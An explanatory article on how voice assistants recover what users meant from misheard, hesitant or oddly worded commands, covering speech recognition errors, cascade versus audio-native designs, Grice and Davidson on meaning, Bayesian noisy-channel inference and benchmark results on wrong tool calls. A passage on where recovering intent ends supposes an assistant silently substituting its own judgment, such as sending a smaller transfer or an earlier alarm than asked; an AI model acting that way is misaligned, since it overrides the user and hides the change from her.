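# How voice assistants work out what a user meant from misheard, hesitant or loosely worded commands

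## From a spoken command to an action

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests. Familiar assistants such as Alexa and Siri set timers and play songs. Newer systems answer customer-service lines, where they can rebook a flight or change an account record during the call. The *intent* of a request is the action the user wanted the assistant to take, as distinct from the words the user spoke. The assistant must infer the intent from a recording of those words. If it infers the wrong intent and acts on it, the result is a *wrong action*, an executed action that the user did not want, even if somebody later undoes it.

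### One command, step by step

In an example from *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* by Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), a user says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" in a noisy room. A microphone turns the sound into a long series of numbers, and a *speech recogniser*, which engineers usually call ASR (automatic speech recognition), turns those numbers into text. This text, the *transcript*, may differ from what the user said. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mostly in their endings, so a little noise over the ending can hide the difference.

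A recogniser scores many candidate transcripts and normally outputs the one with the highest score. Some can also return an *N-best list*, which gives the most likely transcripts of a recording in order of score. For the noisy request, the list might start with "send a package to fifty Oak Street" at 0.50, followed by "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" at 0.45 (invented numbers). An assistant that passes on only the first transcript discards the correct one, which scored nearly as high.

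Scores like these can feed into *confidence*, a system's estimate of the probability that its interpretation is right. Developers can request a similar measure from some commercial recognisers. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* guide describes how to get log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to pieces of the transcript. A value of −0.7 means a probability of about 50%. Only some models supply log probabilities, and the guide still tells developers to check names, numbers and dates by hand.

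Next, a language model reads the transcript along with a description of the software it may use. It responds with a *tool call*, a structured instruction to that software. For the parcel, the call might look like `create_delivery(number=50, street="Oak Street")`. The values in the brackets are the call's *arguments*. The call is well formed, so the delivery software creates the order and a courier drives to the wrong house.

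The later steps worked correctly. The model chose the right tool, filled in the right fields and copied the number exactly as it appeared in the transcript, but the transcript was wrong. If the model had asked the user to repeat the number before ordering, it might have obtained the correct address, though the user would have had to answer one more question. Ivry and colleagues build their test method around this choice between ordering and asking first, scoring both the wrong orders and the extra effort that an assistant imposes on its user.

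In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors like the Oak Street one occur. They ran the same customer-service tasks through one model in typed and spoken conversation. The model filled an argument with a misheard value in 32% of the spoken runs, against 2% of the typed ones. In their setting, a misheard order number tends to produce an error message because the database has no matching record, which gives the assistant a chance to notice the mistake. Mishearing an address as 50 Oak Street is more dangerous if that address exists, because there may be no error message to alert the assistant.

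The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy, *word error rate* (WER), does not separate dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. It adds up the words substituted (S), dropped (D) and added (I, for inserted) in the transcript and divides by the number of words the user actually said (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The Oak Street request has seven words, so mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" gives a word error rate of 1/7, or about 14%. If the recogniser instead gets the number right but drops "a" and writes "Streets" for "Street", the rate doubles to about 29%, yet the parcel still goes to the right address. Some misheard words do far more harm than others, and the gap between error rate and harm can be wider in longer conversations. As Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but barely changes the word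 error rate.

### Cascades and audio-native models

The chain described so far, from speech recogniser to language model to synthetic voice, is called a *cascade*. The main alternative is an *audio-native model*, which takes in the sound itself instead of only a transcript. Some of these models also produce the spoken reply, while others write text for a separate synthetic voice to read.

Both designs are in current use, and so are mixtures of them. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide offers developers a "chained voice pipeline", which is a cascade, and a single model that interprets audio, calls tools and speaks. Its single-model example uses gpt-realtime-2.1. A third product, GPT-Live, uses one model to listen and talk at the same time, and passes reasoning and tool calls to a separate model.

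A cascade loses whatever the transcript leaves out. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) and the overlap between speakers among these losses. If the recogniser writes "fifty" by mistake, the language model also can't tell what else the sound might have been, unless the recogniser passes on its other candidates. But a cascade keeps a written record between its stages, so a developer can see "fifty" in the log and know that the recogniser made the error.

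With an audio-native model, that record is missing or unreliable. The model may interpret a number and act on it without transcribing what the user said. Developers can request a transcript for display, but in OpenAI's system a separate recogniser produces it, so it can differ from the model's interpretation. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript read "I had otoo accident" while the audio-native model replied, correctly, about an auto accident. Presumably the reverse also happens, with a correct transcript on the screen and a wrong value in the tool call.

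The evidence conflicts on whether cascades or models that process audio directly cope better with bad sound. Bogavelli and colleagues tested twelve systems on simulated calls to airline, human-resources and IT-support lines, then added a French accent and coffee-shop noise to the caller's voice. With both added, the cascades' task completion rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points, while the average for models that take in and produce speech directly stayed within 5 points of its clean level. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the opposite. Under a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, a cascade built on the recogniser Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, and the audio-native models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.

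Different tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Billa's noise tests had the systems sort news stories by topic, judge whether a film review was positive, and answer common-sense questions. A system can still get these right when the transcript is missing a word or two. The simulated calls were full of names and codes, where a single wrong character makes the task fail. Billa also tested older audio-native models, so the noise result may not hold for current ones.

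He also compared the audio-native model Ultravox with a cascade that used the same underlying language model. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. He could also read words of the transcript from Ultravox's internal layers. So at least some audio-native models behave much like cascades with a hidden transcript.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare tool calls more directly. They turned written requests with known correct tool calls into synthetic speech, and gave each model the same requests as text, as sound, and as a recogniser's transcript. Scores out of 100 measure how closely the models' tool calls matched the correct ones.

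| Model | Written text | Direct sound | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Every model scored lower on speech than on text, but the choice between processing the audio directly and using a cascade changed the score by at most 1.5 points, and not always in the same direction. The choice of model mattered far more. Laskar and colleagues also examined the commands that a model handled correctly as text but not as speech. Wrong argument values were the most common error for all three models, accounting for 40% to 57% of these failures. Removing the transcript therefore does not solve the Oak Street problem.

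### Misheard, hesitant or unexpectedly worded

In the Oak Street case, the user spoke fluently but the system misheard. A request can also go wrong when the recogniser transcribes every word correctly.

Speakers hesitate and change their minds. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone booking a flight "to New York—actually, wait... make that Boston." Even a perfect transcript contains both cities, so the assistant has to work out that the second replaces the first. It may also act before the correction ends. Interruptions in the flow of speech are called *disfluencies*. They include fillers such as "um", pauses, repetitions, restarts and *self-corrections*, in which speakers replace words they have just said. Lin and colleagues collected 100 recordings of real people making requests and labelled the disfluencies in each, because most earlier tests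 of tool-using assistants had relied on fluent synthetic speech.

Users also word requests in ways the system's designers did not expect. Someone editing a document by voice might say "put 'very' in front of 'good'" to software that accepts only "insert 'very' before 'good'". The software does nothing, even though the speaker did not hesitate and the recogniser transcribed the sentence correctly.

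*VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) reports all of these problems in a study of people correcting text with Apple's Voice Control. When participants paused to plan a command with several parts, the software timed out and discarded what they had already said. They also repeatedly varied the accepted wording in small ways, which the software could not handle. Recognition errors made other commands fail, and each failure could force the user to issue more commands to repair the text. Perfect speech recognition would not have solved the problems with pauses or wording. Voice Control is unusually strict about phrasing, and an assistant built on a language model would show a different mix of problems.

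### What the user cannot see

Someone who types "50" for "15" can see the number on the screen and fix it before pressing Enter. But voice commands are ephemeral, as Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah put it: the speaker cannot inspect them, edit them character by character, or leave them half-finished for a minute while thinking. The command systems they examined allowed pauses of only one to two seconds between the parts of a command.

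Over the phone or on a speaker without a screen, users generally don't find out what the assistant heard unless it tells them. If it mishears a request but answers "Done, your package is on its way", the user has no reason to suspect a mistake until the package fails to arrive. A screen helps, but less than it seems to, because the words on it may come from a separate speech recogniser rather than the model that placed the order.

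### From fixed phrases to tool calls

Early command systems limited uncertainty by requiring the user to say one of a fixed set of phrases. Apple's Voice Control still works largely this way. *How to customize Voice Control commands on your iPhone* explains where to find the list of commands and the phrases that trigger them, and how to make the phone ask for confirmation before it acts. But in May 2026 Apple announced that users would be able to refer to on-screen buttons in their own words, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's New AI Voice Control Feature Hints at Major Siri Upgrade* (2026).

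Home Assistant, a system for controlling lights and appliances at home, still offers a stricter version of this approach. Its Speech-to-Phrase recogniser can output only predefined sentences, which makes it fast. Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant* reports that Speech-to-Phrase takes under a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, whereas Whisper, which tries to transcribe everything, takes around eight. But Speech-to-Phrase cannot handle commands containing arbitrary words. It can turn on a lamp, but it cannot put an item on a shopping list "out of the box", according to Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025).

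Later systems separated the action from its details. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories, picked one intent from a list, and a further step filled that intent's *slots*. The parcel request would become the intent "send package", with one slot for the house number and another for the street. Home Assistant's *Setting up custom sentences in configuration.yaml* shows the scheme still in use, with a "SetVolume" intent and a slot for the media player, although here Home Assistant matches the sentence against templates instead of using a trained classifier. Xu and colleagues describe some research dialogue systems of this generation that carried the recogniser's alternative hypotheses about what was said into their record of what the user wanted, unlike a cascade that passes on a single transcript.

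With language models, developers no longer need to list the ways a user might phrase a command. In the OpenAI guide's sample code, a developer supplies a function called `get_weather` with a one-line description and one argument, `city`, which serves as the slot. The model decides when to call the function, whether the user asks for the weather in Leeds or wonders aloud about needing a coat there.

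Voice Control discards a command that does not fit its patterns, which is annoying but usually harmless. A language model is flexible enough to find a plausible reading for almost any sentence, even one with a misheard word, and some models act on it too readily. Laskar and colleagues tested this with spoken requests, only some of which needed a tool. Qwen3-Omni correctly called a tool in 92.7% of the cases that needed one, but correctly held back in only 43.9% of the cases that did not. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

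## What the user said and what the user meant

A woman lying down for a nap after lunch says "set an alarm for five" while a kettle boils beside her phone. Four things can differ in a request like this. The *sound* in the recording fits "nine" almost as well as "five", because the two words share a vowel and the kettle covers the consonants. The *words spoken* were "set an alarm for five". She *meant* five this afternoon, though the same words could mean five in the morning. An alarm at four would *serve* her better, because she has forgotten that her train leaves at half past four.

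A user asks for an alarm at five. Her intent is what she meant, which is five this afternoon. If the assistant hears "nine", it gets her words wrong. If it hears "five" but sets the alarm for five in the morning, it gets every word right and still takes the wrong action. An alarm at four might be more useful to her, but it isn't her intent because she didn't ask for it.

### Meaning something by a command

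The philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something on a particular occasion. Roughly, she intends her utterance to have some effect on a hearer, and she intends this to happen partly through the hearer recognising that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at another car at night. She wants the other driver to believe that his lights are off, and she relies on him to work out that this is why she is flashing.

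The intended effect of a command is an action, so the intent of a request is the action the user is trying to bring about by getting the assistant to recognise that she wants it. This definition depends only on what the user is trying to do, so it holds whether or not software can recognise intentions as a person does. In 1968 Grice adjusted his account of commands so that the immediate effect is that the hearer should *intend* to act, and the act itself is a further aim. The adjustment suits assistants well because an assistant can understand a request and still fail to carry it out, for example when the network is down.

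Grice also held that a speaker's meaning includes only her *primary intention*. If she wants one effect because it will lead to another, the later effect is not part of her meaning. The woman with the kettle wants an alarm so that she will catch her train, but she meant only the alarm.

Her purpose is still useful evidence. Grice pointed out that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump, and a listener knows this because it is obvious what he is trying to do. An assistant can similarly infer from the time of day that "five" means this afternoon. Grice thought listeners presume that a speaker means what people normally mean by the words, unless they have a good reason to conclude otherwise.

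An assistant cannot directly observe what a user meant. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, therefore requires observable support for any claim about a speaker's meaning, such as an explicit correction, a clarification or what the speaker does next. A user who hangs up on the first ring and says "no, Hannah" provides that support. Abbaschian also counts a difference between the intended and the inferred meaning as a misunderstanding only if it is large enough to matter, for instance by leading the listener to a different action. Uncertainty about whether the user said "call" or "phone" would not matter, because the assistant would do the same thing either way.

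### The wrong word, correctly understood

Someone who says "turn the thermometer up to twenty" almost certainly means the thermostat. This is a malapropism, the use of a wrong word that resembles the right one. The name comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Donald Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, asked how listeners usually understand her without trouble. He answered that they notice a mistake because the standard reading is absurd, then use the similarity in sound to find the right word.

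Davidson described this with two "theories", meaning ways of interpreting a speaker. The *prior theory* is how the listener is prepared to interpret the speaker beforehand, and the *passing theory* is how the listener interprets her when she speaks. A listener meeting Mrs Malaprop for the first time starts with a prior theory in which "epitaphs" means epitaphs, and arrives at a passing theory in which it means epithets. Communication succeeds when the passing theory matches the one the speaker wanted the listener to use. Davidson argued that no fixed rules lead from the prior theory to the passing theory, only rules of thumb together with "wit, luck, and wisdom".

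He concluded from this that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a set of shared conventions that people learn in advance and then apply. Green (2001), in *Davidson's derangement*, objected that malapropisms don't support this conclusion, because the ordinary distinction between what words mean and what speakers mean by them is enough to explain such cases. On this view, "thermometer" keeps its dictionary meaning even when the speaker means the thermostat. Green's explanation is simpler, and an assistant's designer can accept it without losing anything, because on both views the user wants the heating turned up. Davidson's point about rules still applies to assistants, because even a designer who lists "thermometer" as a synonym for "thermostat" cannot list every wrong word a user might say.

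A speaker can mean something different from what her words say only if she thinks the listener has a chance of working it out. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to have meant "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson denied that Humpty Dumpty could have meant this, because he knew that Alice had no way of working it out. Similarly, a user who says "turn on the lamp" while privately wishing for a pizza has not asked for a pizza in any sense, and an assistant that turns on the lamp has understood her correctly.

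### Slips, wrong names and changes of mind

A user who knows the right word can still say the wrong one by a slip of the tongue, such as saying "cancel my Tuesday meeting" when they mean Thursday's. By the definition, the intent is to cancel Thursday's meeting, so cancelling Tuesday's is a wrong action even though the transcript is perfect. If the calendar shows no meeting on Tuesday, the assistant has evidence of a slip. If there is a meeting on both days, a careful human secretary would probably make the same mistake, so the wrong action may not be anybody's fault.

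Cases where the speaker uses the wrong name for the right thing are more complicated. Davidson discusses an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, in which Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a particular man who did not murder Smith. Jones has still referred to the man he had in mind. If somebody else says the same sentence with no particular person in mind, it is about whoever murdered Smith.

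Requests to assistants divide in the same way. A user who says "Call the plumber who came on Monday" usually means a particular plumber, and still wants him if he actually came on Tuesday. A user who says "Book the cheapest flight to Rome" usually wants whichever flight is cheapest, so the assistant should follow the description exactly. The request is harder to interpret when a user says "book the cheapest one" with the 7 a.m. flight in mind, but that flight is not the cheapest. She may care more about the price or the departure time, and the assistant can't tell which from her words.

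A user may start talking before she has decided what she means, which Abbaschian lists as a separate source of misunderstanding. "Find me somewhere nice for Friday" may express only a vague wish for dinner out. In that case, the assistant cannot infer which restaurant she wants because she has not chosen one.

If a user orders a taxi for eight, then decides at half past seven to stay at home without telling the assistant, she will no longer want the taxi when it arrives. But the assistant interpreted her correctly when she spoke. If she later says "cancel that", the new request replaces the old one. A change of destination in mid-sentence also replaces what she said before, provided that the assistant has not already acted.

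### Where recovering intent ends

If a user says "transfer two thousand pounds to Mia" when that would leave too little for Friday's rent, the command is clear even if it seems unwise. In Abbaschian's terms, a listener who understands a message and then rejects it is disagreeing with the speaker rather than misunderstanding them. The assistant might warn the user about the rent, or refuse and tell them so. If it transfers two hundred pounds instead without telling the user, it has overridden them, even if it had good reasons.

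It can be hard to separate what a user said from what she meant, because the same fact can bear on both. People seldom ask to transfer more money than they have, so an assistant can reasonably treat a low balance as some evidence that it misheard the amount. But if it has no real doubt about what she said, it is wrong to favor a smaller amount because of the balance.

An assistant recovers a user's meaning, rather than overriding her, when it meets two conditions. First, it must be able to identify an ordinary way the proposed meaning could have led to this recording, such as a slip, a similar-sounding word, a dropped word or a burst of noise. Second, it must prefer that meaning because the user probably meant it, not because it would be good for her.

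The alarm shows why both conditions matter. An assistant that can see the 4:30 train in the woman's calendar might conclude that she said "five" by mistake and set the alarm for four. Or it might understand that she meant five, judge that she has forgotten the train, and set the alarm for four anyway. Only in the first case is it trying to carry out her request. If she then says "I know about the train, I'm taking a later one," an assistant that was trying to recover her intent sets the alarm for five, while one that was looking after her interests might still argue for the earlier train. Since she cannot see which of these happened, a sensible assistant would mention the train before changing the hour.

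### Inference over a noisy channel

Psychologists and engineers describe the recovery of meaning as inference over a *noisy channel*. The speaker has a meaning in mind, something distorts it on the way, and the listener works backwards from what arrives. The noise includes whatever can go wrong between the two: *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives speech errors, background conversation in a café and wandering attention as examples. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, states how to work backwards:

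P(meaning | sound) ∝ P(sound | meaning) × P(meaning)

The left side, P(meaning | sound), is the probability that the user meant a particular thing, given the sound that arrived. On the right, P(sound | meaning) is the probability that a user with that meaning would have produced this sound, so it measures how well the sound fits the meaning. P(meaning), the *prior*, is how likely that meaning was before the user spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms on the right for every candidate meaning, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

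The formula includes both conditions for recovering intent. If a user clearly says "two thousand", the probability that someone who meant "two hundred" would produce that sound is close to zero, so the product is small even when the prior for "two hundred" is high. The prior must also describe what this user is likely to ask for. If a designer bases it on what users ought to ask for, the assistant will use the formula to override them.

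In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested whether people interpret sentences in roughly this way. They showed volunteers sensible and absurd written sentences online and asked a question after each one to find out how they had understood it. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. A reader who answers that the daughter received the candle has mentally restored a missing "to".

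Readers often mentally corrected implausible sentences. Bader and Meng (2025) summarise the figures in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*. About 50% of answers followed the literal meaning when a "to" seemed to be missing, and about 60% did when there seemed to be one too many, as in "the mother gave the daughter to the candle". Nearly all answers followed the literal meaning when the sentences were sensible. When a correction needed two changes, readers mostly took the sentence literally. For example, "Onto the cat jumped a table" becomes sensible if "onto" moves, which takes one deletion and one insertion. According to MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life*, readers kept the literal meaning of such sentences about 97% of the time.

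Gibson and his co-authors had predicted this effect of distance and three others, all of which the experiments confirmed. Readers were more inclined to assume that a word had been left out than that one had been added. This makes sense if noise is random, because a sentence has only a few words that could be lost, while an added word could be any word in the language, so any particular addition is unlikely. Readers also departed from the literal meaning more often when the material around a sentence seemed full of errors, and less often when absurd sentences were common, presumably because they came to expect absurd meanings.

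### How far the experiments carry

These volunteers were reading, but an assistant has to deal with speech. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a 2017 follow-up in which Gibson and other colleagues played the candle sentence and others like it to listeners. When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners put back the missing "to" more often. In a 2018 experiment, readers who had seen a source swap words around were more likely to take "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to mean "the grandmother cleaned the oven" than readers who had seen a mixture of errors. People seem to learn what kind of mistake a source makes as well as how often.

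Wu and Cai's model quantifies the effect of trust in a speaker's words. In their worked example, a reliable speaker's words favour the literal reading over a rival by odds of about seventy to one, while the same words from an unreliable speaker favour it by only about four to one. To overcome that evidence, the rival reading must be about seventy times as likely beforehand if the speaker is reliable, but only about four times as likely if she is unreliable. If assistants behave similarly, the users whose speech they recognise worst will also be the ones whose requests they most readily replace with something more ordinary.

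Researchers agree that people reinterpret absurd sentences but disagree about why. Bader and Meng describe rival explanations. People may settle quickly on a "good enough" meaning without fully working out the grammar, or they may understand the sentence correctly but make a mistake when answering the question about it. Either would produce some of the same answers without any weighing of probabilities.

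Bader and Meng's experiments, in German, support the noisy-channel account but narrow it. German marks who did what to whom with small words such as "der" and "den", so a reader can repair "the lettuce watered the gardener" by swapping either the nouns or the small words. When the absurd sentence put its subject first, as German sentences usually do, readers rarely reinterpreted it. When it put its object first, the share of literal answers fell to about 73%. Swapping the small words in an object-first sentence gives it both a sensible meaning and the more common word order. Yet when Bader and Meng asked people outright to correct the sentences, they often swapped the nouns, a repair that had apparently not occurred to readers who were only answering questions. The repairs people consider therefore depend on the task, and an experiment with yes-or-no questions can't show a designer exactly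 how a person would interpret a command.

*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) tests the arithmetic more directly, using sentences like "more people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean. The researchers combined probabilities from language models with corrections that people considered plausible to calculate how likely each intended sentence was. The results helped predict how strongly each sentence gave readers the illusion of making sense.

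Language models can also favour the plausible reading. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave seven of them sentences such as "the cocktail blended the bartender", with sums scattered between the words. When GPT-4o had to solve the sums as well as answer a question about the sentence, it more often answered as though the bartender had blended the cocktail. o3-mini and o4-mini shifted in the same direction but stayed close to 100% correct. For the other four models, the presence of the sums lowered accuracy on absurd sentences even when the models could ignore them. All seven are older models, and spoken requests don't have sums scattered through them, but the result suggests that a messy transcript may push a language model towards what people usually say. This matters when developers use one to rewrite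 a recogniser's output.

### Anna and Hannah

A user calls Anna nine times as often as she calls Hannah. One day she asks her assistant to call one of them, and the recording is unclear. About 60% of her requests for Hannah sound like this, compared with 20% of her requests for Anna, so the sound fits "Hannah" three times better. Bayes' rule combines the fit of the sound with how often she calls each person.

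| Meaning | Prior | Fit to the sound | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Anna | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75 |
| Call Hannah | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25 |

The user is much more likely to have meant Anna, although she probably sounded as if she said "Hannah". Out of 1,000 requests, 900 are for Anna, and 180 of those sound like this one. The other 100 are for Hannah, and 60 of those sound like this one. An assistant that always takes the likeliest reading will call Anna all 240 times and be right 180 times, or three times in four. An assistant that went by sound alone would call Hannah every time and be right only 60 times.

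Expectation has therefore cut the errors from 180 to 60, but every remaining error falls on a request for Hannah, because the assistant always chooses Anna when it hears a sound like this one. Repeating the request won't help if it sounds the same and the assistant treats it as new. So although the assistant is right three times in four, it seems to the user to be unable to call Hannah.

The same thing will happen wherever an assistant relies on expectation to make up for poor sound. It will handle common requests better, but its errors will be concentrated in unusual ones. An average over all requests will hide this because few of them are unusual. Unusual requests are no less important, though. Someone may call her sister every day and her landlord once a year, when the ceiling is leaking. Whether a probability of 0.75 is enough to place a call depends on how serious a mistake would be.

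People make the same kind of mistake. In Lev-Ari's *Comprehending non-native speakers* (2015), listeners clicked on pictures as a speaker named them. After she named a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, listeners expected another imaginary creature, and there was a mermaid on the screen. She then asked for the "ferry", which sounds just like "fairy" in the local dialect. Listeners clicked on the mermaid instead of the ferry more often when the speaker was not a native speaker of English. They trusted her words less, so they were more likely to misinterpret a request they had not expected.

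If an assistant learns from its own history, its errors can also compound. Suppose that it handles all the clearer requests correctly and counts every call it places as a sign of whom the user likes to call. After those 1,000 requests, its records will show 960 calls to Anna and 40 to Hannah, a ratio of 24 to one instead of the true nine to one. A recording will then have to fit "Hannah" more than 24 times better than "Anna" for the assistant to choose Hannah, rather than more than nine times better. Leaving out calls that the user cut off at once would remove some of this distortion.

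A better remedy is a prior that reflects recent events. If the user has just missed a call from Hannah, the user's usual habits are a poor guide, and it might be reasonable to give each name a prior of 0.5. The products are then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Anna and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for Hannah, which gives Hannah a probability of 0.75. The missed call plays the same role as the fire in Grice's "pump" example. The assistant will still be wrong some of the time, but now the errors will occur when the user ignores the missed call and rings Anna.

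## Recognition errors that change the action

The Oak Street parcel went astray because of one misheard number, while other mistakes in the same request would have done no harm.

### One wrong word at a time

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) measured how much the effect of a recognition error depends on which word is wrong. Its test, SpeechEvalX, uses 594 English requests, of which 540 should lead to a single tool call and 54 to none. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose the correct action 82.3% of the time when given perfect transcripts. With transcripts from speech recognisers, its accuracy fell to 74.9% for Whisper large-v3, 73.2% for SenseVoice-Small and 71.9% for Paraformer.

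The three recognisers had word error rates of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, and the one with the lowest rate also led to the most correct actions. Word error rate can therefore help a developer choose between recognisers, but it is much less useful for predicting how much harm a particular mistake will do.

Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of mistakes by deliberately adding them to perfect transcripts. In "Set the temperature to 22", replacing "the" with "a" and replacing "22" with "32" both substitute one word, but only the second changes the heating. The researchers found 210 requests in which they could change a word of every kind they wanted to study. They altered each request in seven ways, one at a time, and gave every version to the language model. Because they tested every kind of change on the same requests, differences between kinds cannot be due to some requests being harder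 than others.

| Kind of word changed | Actions spoiled | Actions fixed by luck | Net loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Word that selects the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Other word with no role in the action | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

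Occasionally the model chose the wrong action from the perfect transcript but the right one from an altered transcript. The net loss subtracts these cases, so for negations it is (58 − 4) / 210, or 25.7 percentage points. This is about nine times the net loss from changing a function word.

The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the size of the losses. Only 51 of the 210 number changes spoiled the call, though one would expect a changed number to spoil nearly every call that uses it. Lenient scoring might explain this, or the model may sometimes have guessed the original number from the rest of the sentence.

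Wang and colleagues also looked at the mistakes that the three recognisers made on their own. The action failed for 20 of the 42 transcripts with a damaged negation, 35 of the 104 with a damaged number, and 19 of the 201 with a damaged function word. Damaged negations had the highest failure rate but were fairly rare. Damaged names and numbers were more common, so they accompanied more failures in total (37 and 35). Some transcripts contained several errors, so one failure can appear in more than one of these counts.

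The kind of word misheard also helps to predict whether an action will fail. Wang and colleagues measured how often predictions rated a failing case as riskier than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Simple features, such as the share of words changed and the length of the request, scored 0.62. Adding two measures of how far the sentence's meaning had shifted raised the score to 0.70, adding whether the error hit an important word raised it to 0.73, and adding which kind of word it hit raised it to 0.78. These predictions require the correct transcript, so developers can use them to test an assistant, but the assistant cannot use them during a call.

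The experiment covered only English and used synthetic speech. Its main language model has about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might detect nonsensical values more often. A second model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked the seven kinds of word in the same order. The edits match in the number of words changed, but not in how likely a recogniser is to make each mistake.

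Testing on synthetic speech probably makes recognisers look more accurate than they are. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of real children with synthetic child voices speaking the same words. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real ones, which had hesitations and unsteady pronunciation that the synthetic voices lacked.

### Why a misheard value is hard to notice

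Software can confirm that a tool call names a real tool, includes every required argument and gives a number as the house number. The call for 50 Oak Street would pass all these checks.

Checking the form of a call could have caught at most a quarter of the 216 actions that Wang and colleagues' edits spoiled. Of these, 103 had a wrong value in an otherwise correct call, 42 used the wrong tool, and 17 involved a wrong decision about whether to call a tool at all. The check could have caught only the other 54, of which 48 had missing or invalid arguments and 6 were malformed.

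Laskar and colleagues sorted the failures that appeared only when requests were spoken into four similar types. In a *decision error*, the model makes the wrong choice about whether to use a tool. In a *tool-selection error*, it calls the wrong tool. In an *argument-schema error*, it picks the right tool but leaves out a required argument or adds an invalid one. In an *argument-value error*, it picks the right tool and the right arguments but fills in a wrong value. Laskar and colleagues found these shares:

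| Type of error | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument value | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| Decision | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
| Tool selection | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Argument schema | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |

Decision errors, in which the language model misjudges whether to act, were much more common here than among Wang and colleagues' spoiled actions, where they made up 8%. Changing one word in a transcript seldom caused such errors, but replacing the text with sound often did. Laskar and colleagues conclude that better speech recognition alone may not close the gap between typed and spoken requests. Chance may account for part of the difference, because some of their models ran with settings that let answers vary between attempts.

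Every request in that comparison needed a tool call, so a decision error presumably meant that the model made no call. The user would notice that nothing had happened. If the model makes a call with a wrong value, the assistant acts on it and reports success, so the user may miss the error.

A wrong digit in a payment card number is easier to catch than a wrong address, because the number includes a check digit that makes any single wrong digit detectable. Dates, amounts and quantities have no check digit. If a user asks to move fifteen pounds and the assistant tries to move fifty, the bank's software will reject the transfer only if the account holds less than fifty.

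Even when the software does return an error, the assistant may not identify the cause. In the customer-service tests by Fan and colleagues, 42% of tool calls failed when requests were spoken, compared with 26% when they were typed. After a failure, the model often repeated the same call with the same misheard value. It got stuck repeating calls in 29% of spoken runs and 18% of typed ones.

Fan and colleagues then trained the model, an open version of Qwen3-Omni, by rewarding successful tool calls and penalising failed ones. On a separate set of simulated calls, the trained model recovered from a mishearing 62% of the time, up from 42%. It had learned to do three things that nobody had programmed: ask callers to spell their names, retry a search with a corrected spelling, and search by another detail when the first found nothing.

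This reward-based training works best on errors that show up in the database's response. If the assistant mishears "fifteen pounds" as "fifty pounds", the transfer still goes through and earns the same small reward as a correct one. A final check during training compares the database with the correct result and withholds the main reward if they differ, but an assistant dealing with real customers has no correct result to compare with.

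### Words that nobody said

A recogniser can also write words that correspond to nothing in the recording, which engineers call *hallucinations*. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the term only for fluent text that the sound does not support, not for garbled fragments or endless repetitions. In one of their examples, a speaker said that many things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", and the recogniser ended the sentence with "look like a diamond sword".

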